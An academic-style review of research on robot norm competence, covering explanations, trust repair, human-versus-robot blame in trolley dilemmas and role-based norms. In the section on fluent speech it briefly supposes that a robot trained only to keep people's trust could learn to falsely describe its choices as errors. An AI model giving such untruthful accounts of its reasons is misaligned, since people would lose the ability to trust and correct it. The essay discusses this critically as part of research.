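A person who faces criticism usually has to explain what happened. In research going back to 1999, Malle found that people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. They explain an intentional act by the agent's *reasons*, the beliefs and desires that led the agent to choose it, and unintentional behaviour by the *causes* that produced it without that choice. Someone who broke a norm intentionally can therefore try to justify the act with good reasons, while someone who broke it by accident can offer a cause as an excuse. Malle and Scheutz think robots must make the same distinction for people to understand and accept them.

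The library robot's explanation to the reader should depend on how his notes ended up on the floor. If it pushed them aside on purpose, it could say, "I moved your notes because the coffee was about to reach the atlas." The reader might accept this or reply that the robot should have lifted the atlas instead. If the robot's wheel slipped and its arm hit the notes, it should say so. The reader could then ask whether it should have driven more slowly on a wet floor. To answer, the robot would have to simulate what would have happened at a lower speed. Malle and Scheutz think such simulations are possible but extremely challenging, unless designers limit the causes and norms the robot has to consider.

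The wrong kind of explanation would mislead the reader. If the robot had pushed the notes deliberately, "my arm moved to the left" would be true but evasive. If it had pushed them by accident, "I wanted to protect the atlas" would make the push sound deliberate.

Malle and Scheutz propose that a robot should count behaviour as intentional if it went as planned and as unintentional if it deviated from the plan. They give collateral damage as the most prominent example of unintentional behaviour, but such damage often involves no deviation from the plan. Suppose the robot predicted that lifting the atlas would spill coffee on the notes, and lifted it anyway. It did not aim to ruin the notes, but the damage was not an accident, because nothing deviated from its plan. The robot should explain to the reader why accepting that harm was justified. It therefore needs a third category for side effects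 it knowingly brought about. Guglielmo and Malle's participants tended to describe the chairman's harm to the environment this way.

### Whether a robot's explanations restore trust

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared the two kinds of explanation. After participants encountered a hazard, their human or robot partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second repaired trust only in its ability. The researchers found no differences between human and robot partners.

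In this experiment, an excuse worked better than a reason. This is compatible with Malle's account, in which only a good reason justifies a violation, because many people would not accept speed as a good reason for exposing a partner to danger. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, treat a justification as an appeal to a norm that takes precedence over the one the robot broke. They cite earlier research in which justifications reduced blame and repaired trust after robots violated social norms. Justifications may help even when people disagree with the robot's moral choice, as the title of Phillips and Malle's *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement* (2025) indicates.

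Other experiments suggest that explanations have a limited effect on how people judge robots. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, Banks and Koban had a robot explain morally ambiguous behaviour by appealing to its own interests, other people's interests, what is good, what is logical or what is normal. When people watched the robot on video, the type of explanation had no significant effect on their judgments. When the robot was in the room, the appeal to what is normal reduced the responsibility people assigned to it, but only for behaviour related to liberty and oppression. None of the explanations changed how much people trusted the robot. Explanations may matter more after a clear violation than after ambiguous behaviour.

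They may also matter less if the robot keeps offending. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated trust several times, and no repair strategy restored trust to its original level. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), people worked with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust and then tried to repair it, and compensation was the most effective strategy. Malle and Scheutz did not include compensation in their 2019 list of responses, which were to justify a violation, apologise for it or declare an intention to do better. The reader might prefer a fresh copy of his notes to any of these.

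### A question that changed people's view of a norm

A robot can also affect people's norms without criticising or justifying anything. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied what happens when a robot asks for clarification of an immoral request. In robot architectures of the time, the language system typically asked which object a speaker meant before any other component had checked whether the action was permissible. DIARC, the architecture from Scheutz's laboratory, worked this way. A robot that would never damage a computer could therefore ask which computer to knock over, and so seem willing to do it.

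The researchers recruited 60 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 58. Participants first watched a video that presented the computers in a laboratory as important equipment. They then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), how permissible it would be for the robot to knock one over and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. In a second video, half of them saw a man ask the robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the left one or the right one. The others saw the same conversation, but about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave both ratings again.

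At first, people considered the act clearly wrong, rating it about 2 on average. After the second video, those who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over rated the act as more permissible. Their ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than the other group's, and their estimates of the robot's own view rose by a similar amount. The data on people's own views were about 310 times more likely if the two videos had different effects than if they did not.

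This is strong evidence that the conversation changed people's answers, but Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's request alone, without the robot's question, could have had this effect. Someone who works in the laboratory might have a good reason for the request or the authority to permit the act, so participants might have seen an exception to the norm and still held it as strongly as before. The researchers also did not test whether a human assistant who asked the same question would have had more or less influence, and they did not measure behaviour or how long the effect lasted.

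Even so, the misleading question is a design fault. A robot could avoid it by checking every interpretation of a request against its norms before asking which one the speaker intended. If none is permissible, it should refuse or challenge the request. Jackson and Williams suggested it could reply, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) addresses the same problem.

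### Fluent speech and the reasons behind an act

In 2015 Malle and Scheutz thought it feasible for a robot with well-developed language skills to express its moral judgments and decisions. Language models now have those skills. They can discuss most violations, soften or sharpen a remark, and produce an excuse or a justification on request, without a hand-built list of moral words. The 2014 prediction about the importance of speech also looks sound, since people now deal with many AI systems in ordinary language. However, a fluent robot may still misjudge whether it has the standing to criticise someone, and its explanations may be false.

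When the library robot says that it moved the notes to save the atlas, it claims both that saving the atlas was a good enough reason to move them and that it acted for that reason. A language model could produce the first claim from a description of the scene alone, as an uninvolved person could. Participants in Rosero and colleagues' study, for instance, offered justifications for a robot's deceptive behaviour, least often when the robot had hidden something about itself. Such a justification can be sensible without describing what led the robot to act.

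Listeners may not notice when a robot describes a choice as an error. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, trust depended on whether the partner described its behaviour as an error or a choice. If designers trained a robot only to keep people's trust, it could learn to describe its choices as errors.

A better test is to change the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes too. LUDIUS, the 2026 benchmark for household robots, did something similar by reversing the house rules. If a robot says it left a window shut because the rules require this, but also leaves it shut when the rules require it to be open, the rule was probably not its reason. LUDIUS tests whether models follow rules, not whether they explain themselves truthfully, but researchers could use the same method for both.

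An explanation can also be truthful and still fail as a justification. In Wynn and colleagues' simulations, the model added quirks that were not enforced to its statement of the norm. That statement may have accurately described the pattern the model was following, but the model could not have justified the quirks by appealing to the community.

A robot with an explicit store of norms could record which norm gave it a goal and which one it overrode before anyone asks for an explanation. But the record helps only if the robot's language system uses it. DIARC generated clarification questions without using its moral reasoning component. A robot that plans with explicit norms but speaks through a separate language model could have the same problem, and its fluency would make the problem harder to notice. Designers could require the robot to base its explanations on this record and to say so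 when the record contains no reason.

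## Are the capacities separate in people, and is the human case the right model for robots?

A designer might give the library robot separate components for storing norms, planning and talking because it has to do all three jobs, or because the designer believes the human mind has separate parts for them and wants the robot to resemble it. The division of norm competence into five capacities can likewise be a list of jobs or a claim about mental parts. The list could be right even if people did every job with the same mental process, but the claim about mental parts needs evidence about people.

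### What the framework claims about the mind

Malle and Scheutz commit mainly to a list of functions for a robot to perform. In 2014 they called the capacities that make people morally competent "candidates" for a robot, and in their 2019 handbook chapter they asked how engineers could implement "analogous" competences, which need not work the same way as the human capacities.

Malle and Scheutz also make a modest psychological claim in their 2015 paper on when people will regard robots as morally competent. They argue that knowing norms and detecting violations does not automatically enable someone to act on norms, and they mention young children and autistic people as examples. Their argument requires that some people have the first two capacities without the third, but each capacity does not need its own mechanism. The claim is therefore compatible with Malle's view that the brain has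 no single moral module.

Because the 2015 diagram places norms near the bottom, it allows for people who know a norm and do not act on it, but not for people who comply with a norm without knowing it. The 2019 definition by Malle and colleagues also rules out the second case. Under that definition, people comply with a norm only if they know of it, so no experiment could find compliance without a norm representation.

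### Children who know a norm and do not follow it

Malle and Scheutz write that young children can detect a number of violations but often struggle to integrate norms into their own plans. The one study they cite at this point, by Natasha Kirkham and colleagues, found that infants learned regularities in sequences of coloured shapes. It helps explain how children might pick up patterns of behaviour, but it did not test whether they follow norms.

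Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris provided better evidence in *I Should but I Won't* (2013). Children aged three to eight said that they and other children should share stickers equally. When they had stickers to divide, only the seven- and eight-year-olds shared them equally. In a second study, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. Differences in measured self-control did not explain why older children shared more. The researchers concluded that even three-year-olds know the norm, but that children give it more weight as they grow older.

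These experiments clearly show that knowing a norm is separate from acting on it. They give less support to the idea that children have trouble with planning. A child who correctly predicts that she will keep most of the stickers seems to plan well enough, but to want the stickers more than to be fair. A single system that weighs norms and desires together could produce the same behavior.

### How autistic adults judged violations

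For autistic people, Malle and Scheutz cite two 2011 studies by Tiziana Zalla and colleagues. Both asked adults with diagnoses of high-functioning autism or Asperger syndrome to judge short stories. In *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders*, the stories described moral violations, breaches of convention and disgusting acts. The autistic participants distinguished breaches of convention from the other two by permissibility, seriousness and whether an authority could allow them. However, they did not rate the moral violations as more serious than the disgusting acts, and they seldom cited the victim's welfare to justify their moral judgments.

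Neither study measured what the participants did in everyday life, so neither can show a gap between judging and acting. The 2015 paper makes a general claim about autistic people's everyday behaviour without citing a source. An autistic person who breaks a norm may have failed to build it into a plan, but it is also possible that nobody had ever stated the norm, or that a noisy room made it too hard to follow.

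The findings bear more directly on the difference between judging an act and justifying the judgment, which is part of talking about norms. Even here they are ambiguous, because the participants may have judged for the usual reasons but put them into words differently, or they may have had different reasons.

### Psychopathy and brain injury

Malle and Scheutz cite a brain-imaging study of criminal psychopaths to show that people can make moral judgments without much emotion. Research on psychopathy also bears on the gap between judging what is right and doing it. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups found it less permissible to sacrifice someone through physical contact than from a distance, and the psychopathic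 offenders' pattern of judgments across the dilemmas matched those of the other two groups. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care about this knowledge.

With only 14 people in the main group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In 2012 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that prisoners with psychopathy were more willing than other prisoners to endorse some harmful sacrifices. A review of many studies by Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgments. It is therefore more accurate to say that people with psychopathy make nearly normal moral judgments.

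The gap between judgment and conduct in people with psychopathy is also less unusual than it looks. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly from antisocial behaviour, so people with the diagnosis are bound to have broken norms. The other offenders in Cima's study also judged normally and had broken the law. The hospital visitors who dropped handbills in Cialdini's parking garage broke the norm against littering, although presumably nearly all of them knew it.

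Brain injuries provide a sharper contrast, because they can change the behaviour of someone who used to behave well. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a man whose personal and working life fell apart after surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. In tests he could still think of ways to handle social situations, foresee their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered injuries to similar areas before they were 16 months old. They behaved badly too, but unlike EVR they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems.

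Any conclusion is tentative with so few patients, but the comparison suggests that an adult can lose the ability to act on norms and still know them, while a child may need that ability to learn them. If so, capacities that look separate in adults depend on each other during learning, which an engineer who studied only adults would miss.

### What these gaps can prove

If someone knows a norm but does not act on it, then knowing and acting are different abilities. The mind need not have a separate part for each, because one may just be harder than the other. Saying that people should be quiet in a library is easier than whispering during an exciting phone call, so tiredness or a brain injury could affect the whispering first even if both depended on the same system. Similarly, someone with a bad knee may be able to walk but not run, although both use the same legs.

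Psychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one person can do A but not B and another can do B but not A. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern, because neither task is harder for everyone. For norms, the second person would have to comply without knowing what the community expects, which the 2019 definition rules out. Even a double dissociation would not prove that the capacities are separate. In 1995 David Plaut showed that damage to different places in a simulated reading network could impair its reading of concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word.

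A more direct test would measure all five capacities in many people, using many norms, and check whether the scores fall into five groups. The existing evidence is strongest for a difference between knowing a norm and acting on it. Some evidence also supports a difference between representing norms and talking about them, since the two-year-olds in Rakoczy's experiments objected to mistakes but hardly used normative language. Very little evidence suggests that people learn norms, store them and reason with them by separate means.

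### Accounts that divide norm psychology differently

Heyes disputes that people inherit mechanisms specifically for norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she starts from behaviour, which she divides into compliance, enforcement and commentary. She explains this behaviour by two kinds of process. Implicit processes are inherited, but they serve many purposes and occur in many species. Explicit processes are specific to norms, and children build them from reasoning and their understanding of other minds by interacting with the people around them.

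On Heyes's view, a child might first whisper in the library only because loud talk brought frowns, without storing any rule. Later, when her parents explain that people are trying to read, she would understand whispering as a rule that applies to everyone. Heyes would treat much of norm learning as ordinary learning, and explicit representation and reasoning as products of upbringing. Talking would become more important, because it is one of the capacities and also helps to create the others. Heyes also includes enforcement, which the five-part division leaves out. If she is right, engineers do not need to find an inborn norm mechanism to copy.

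Westra and Andrews go further, proposing that psychologists begin with "normative regularities", patterns of conformity that a community maintains, without assuming anything about the mental processes behind them. They expect many different mechanisms to sustain these patterns, varying between norms and between individuals. One person in a library might be quiet because she knows the rule, another out of habit, and a third because he copies whoever is nearby.

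This would make an internal representation of the norm optional, along with any reasoning that uses it. The five capacities could still be a useful list of jobs, but they would not describe every person who follows a norm. The account does make different predictions about the three readers, though a critic could object that its many mechanisms make it hard to refute. If the librarian announced that everyone could talk that afternoon, the reader who was following the rule could start at once, the reader with the habit would probably go on whispering, and the third would wait to see what others did.

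Scheutz himself has questioned whether representation is a separate capacity. In *Extended Norms*, Arnold and Scheutz draw on the philosophical idea of the "extended mind", that thinking can partly depend on things outside the head. They argue that external cues and an agent's own attempts to apply a norm help sustain it, and that people and robots must share information and revise their plans together. For example, the robot might have to settle with the librarian whether the quiet rule still applies during an evening reception in the reading room. Representing the norm, acting on it and talking about it would then be parts of one process. The robot would still need some internal state to understand the librarian's answer, and Arnold and Scheutz object only to locating norms *solely* inside the machine.

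None of these accounts has displaced the others. They differ mostly on how people do the jobs on the list, and much less on whether communities need those jobs done. An engineer can therefore still use the five capacities to plan a robot's tests without building a separate component for each.

### One dilemma, two kinds of agent

Even a perfect account of human norm psychology would not show that a robot should behave as a person would. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) examined this with a trolley problem set in a coal mine. A runaway train is about to hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. A repairman, or in the other version a "state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner working with a headset on.

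In the first experiment, 73.5% of participants found it permissible for the robot to switch the train, compared with 65.4% for the human. In the second, participants learned what the agent had decided and judged whether the decision was morally wrong. For the human, 49% called switching the train wrong and 15% called not switching it wrong. For the robot, the figures were 13% and 30%. The researchers concluded that people apply different moral norms to human and robot agents.

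Later work does not support the wording of the 2015 subtitle. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed the 127 participants' permissibility answers and found that the gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). They also reported that the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable in unpublished replications in the United States. Summarising their research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) wrote that people impose the same norms on both agents when asked how they should decide, but judge the decisions differently once they know what each agent did.

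The more durable difference is in blame. Komatsu and colleagues repeated the mine story with 503 people in Japan. They then ran a second version with 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. In this version, the agent could save the four miners by opening a chute, but a single miner would fall through it to his death. The table shows the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Human acts | Robot acts | Human does nothing | Robot does nothing |
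|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Japan, 2021, side rail | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Japan and United States, 2021, chute | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In 2015, people blamed the robot less than the human for acting and more for doing nothing. In the later experiments, only the extra blame for doing nothing remained, at about half the size. In the chute experiment, this difference was not statistically reliable among the American participants alone. Komatsu and colleagues mention a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans in which the difference appeared on average but was small. In every row of the table, people blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing.

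Komatsu and colleagues found a larger gap, of almost 17 points, among people who had called it permissible to open the chute and then learned that the agent had not done so. They reasoned that these people saw the inaction as a norm violation. That does not follow, because an agent that is permitted to open the chute may also be permitted to leave it shut. Asking whether the agent was obligated to open the chute, rather than permitted to, would have been a better test.

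The samples also leave out people who rejected the question. In the chute experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the American participants who read about a robot refused to treat it as a target of moral judgment, for example because it only follows its program. Participants raised these objections more often when they explained their blame (18.2%) than when they explained what was permissible (4.6%). People thus seem readier to hold a robot to a norm than to blame it for violating one, which fits the framework's distinction between norms and agent judgments.

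### How fragile the difference is

Small changes to the story can remove the difference between humans and robots. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a draft that shares its title with the 2021 chapter, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which the single miner's body slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others. Overall, 36% called it wrong to direct the train towards him and 16% called it wrong not to. Neither these judgments nor blame differed between the human and the robot. The new wording also stressed that the four miners would be saved, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

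Participants then judged the other agent in the same situation. Of those who judged the human first, 14% called his failure to act wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot. A robot's decision may therefore change the standard people apply to one another.

The robot's appearance also matters. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies that added drawings to the story. The difference from humans appeared when the drawing showed a mechanical-looking robot, but not when it showed a humanoid one. Someone who reads only the words "repair robot" probably imagines a mechanical-looking one, so the original result may not apply to a care robot with a face.

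In medicine, the difference can favour inaction. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Participants approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. They judged the two doctors alike for keeping life support going and for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection. These results show that people don't always judge machines more harshly than humans, and that their judgements don't follow a simple rule that robots should always act to save the greater number.

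### What the experiments mean for design

Malle and Scheutz argue that people blame the robot more because they cannot imagine its experience. People can put themselves in the repairman's place and feel how hard it would be to kill someone, so they excuse him for doing nothing, but they do not grant the robot the same justification. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle and colleagues add that people less readily see artificial agents as part of social structures. Laakasuo and colleagues found that doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the effect in their experiments.

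If this is right, a robot could copy a good human decision exactly and still be blamed more than the person would be. The robot would have to state reasons that people supply for one another unprompted, so a robot designed to explain itself only as much as people do would explain too little.

In some communities, the norms for robots may also differ from those for people. In the chute experiment, 50.6% of Japanese participants found it permissible for the robot to act and 39.7% for the human, while Americans judged the two similarly (54.8% and 56.8%). The framework's data on libraries and boardrooms came from picture experiments that asked what *people* may or must do there. A library visitor may sit in an armchair and read all afternoon, but a robot that stood in front of the armchairs for as long would be in the way. To equip a robot, researchers would need to ask about robots too.

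### Norms that come from roles

In *Toward Hybrid Relational-Normative Models of Robot Cognition*, Wen (2021) argues that Malle and Scheutz rely too heavily on norms. She draws on Confucian role ethics, in which people's duties come from their roles in relation to others, such as parent, child, teacher or student, and people become good by living out those roles. A robot using this approach would judge whether an action is benevolent given the robot's role towards each person affected. The version of DIARC that Wen describes, by contrast, checked actions and their immediate results only against lists of forbidden actions and results.

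A librarian may tell a noisy reader to leave the library, but another reader may not. Malle and colleagues can reply that their framework already handles this, since in 2019 they counted the agent's role and the roles of the people present among the features of a context. The formula for the norm could include "the speaker is a librarian" in its context. This is a good reply for duties that someone can list.

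Relying on stored norms works less well for open-ended duties. A librarian is supposed to look after the readers, which could mean finding a chair for someone who feels faint or lowering a blind against the sun. A robot that understood this role might lower the blind even if nobody had stored a norm about blinds, but one that only looked up norms would not. The framework's abstract principles could fill this gap, but the robot would then have to work out what "look after the readers" requires, which is the kind of reasoning Wen wants to add. She proposes a hybrid that would use both roles and norms in every part of the framework. In 2021 she was still developing the representations it needs, so it was not yet a tested alternative.

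Wen and her colleagues had tested one part of the idea, moral language that appeals to roles. In an online task, they compared it with language that appeals to norms, to see how well each got people to meet the expectations of their role. Their results suggested that role-based language may work better when people also do a reflection exercise. This is limited support for one way of talking, and it does not show that robots should make decisions by role.

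*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of how norms depend on relationships. It starts from a psychological model that sorts what people in a relationship do for each other into care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. For example, a boss may give orders to an employee, but not the other way round. The model divides norms by what a relationship is for, and is compatible with any division of the capacities people use to follow them.

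Earp and colleagues illustrate this with a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, changes the subject and recommends that he look for help elsewhere. This response would be a serious failure in a program that screens people for mental health problems, but could be a sensible limit for a mathematics tutor.

They also ask how far these human norms should carry over to machines, a problem for any framework modeled on people. An AI system doesn't get tired and probably has no conscious experience. People may limit how much care they ask of a friend because friends have needs of their own, but a companion robot would not give them that reason. A company also shapes what the machine does. The library robot might seem to be a reader's assistant while also serving the firm that sold it, and the norms for human assistants do not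 fully cover this arrangement.

### When the community's norms are wrong

A robot could have every capacity on the list and still help a community do something terrible. If most people in a town refused to serve members of a minority and demanded the same of one another, the refusal would be a norm under the 2019 definition. A robot that learned this norm correctly, followed it and explained it politely would be norm-competent.

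This objection is central to Olson's distinction in *A Formal Theory of Norms* between describing a population's norms and determining what one should do. He defines morality as a set of objective norms that may conflict with a society's own and may not exist in anyone's mind or behaviour. A learner that only gathers a population's beliefs could therefore learn them perfectly and still get morality wrong. His examples include a tweet from Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

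Olson proposes adding a moral reasoner that examines norms before the agent adopts them. He and Forbus had already tested this approach in 2023 by giving a learner some fixed moral prohibitions and then deliberately bad testimony. The learner could still judge moral questions correctly and also learned the local conventions. In the library, such a robot could accept an odd rule about where to leave umbrellas and reject an instruction to lock someone in the basement.

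Malle and Scheutz can reply that they promised only to describe what people expect of one another. They can also point out that their hierarchy of norms has general values, such as fairness, at the top. A community that turns some readers away may also value fairness, and a robot that represented both the practice and the value could notice the conflict and ask about it. Reformers often appeal to a principle that their opponents already accept. This second reply fails for a community that does not value fairness, or that believes fairness applies only to its own members.

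Olson's remedy depends on the robot's makers choosing the right fixed prohibitions. If they choose badly, the robot will resist correction from people who know better. A short list of grave prohibitions, such as bans on killing and torture, carries less of this risk than a complete moral theory, but it would not have helped the readers who were turned away.

Research on people gives some support for treating a few norms differently from the rest. In studies starting with those of Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana, young children tended to say that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that where to put one's coat depends on what the teacher says. Olson and Forbus modelled their test on this research. The distinction is less clear in adults. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that people's judgments of some harmful acts, such as whipping a sailor, depended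 on authority and on when the story was set.

The framework stores moral and conventional norms together. They can differ in strength, but the community could abolish either kind. A ban on hitting would be a very strong norm, but enough contrary evidence could still reverse it. If most people think some prohibitions are beyond anyone's authority to change, a robot modelled closely on people would also need some norms that it keeps even when the people around it stop following them.
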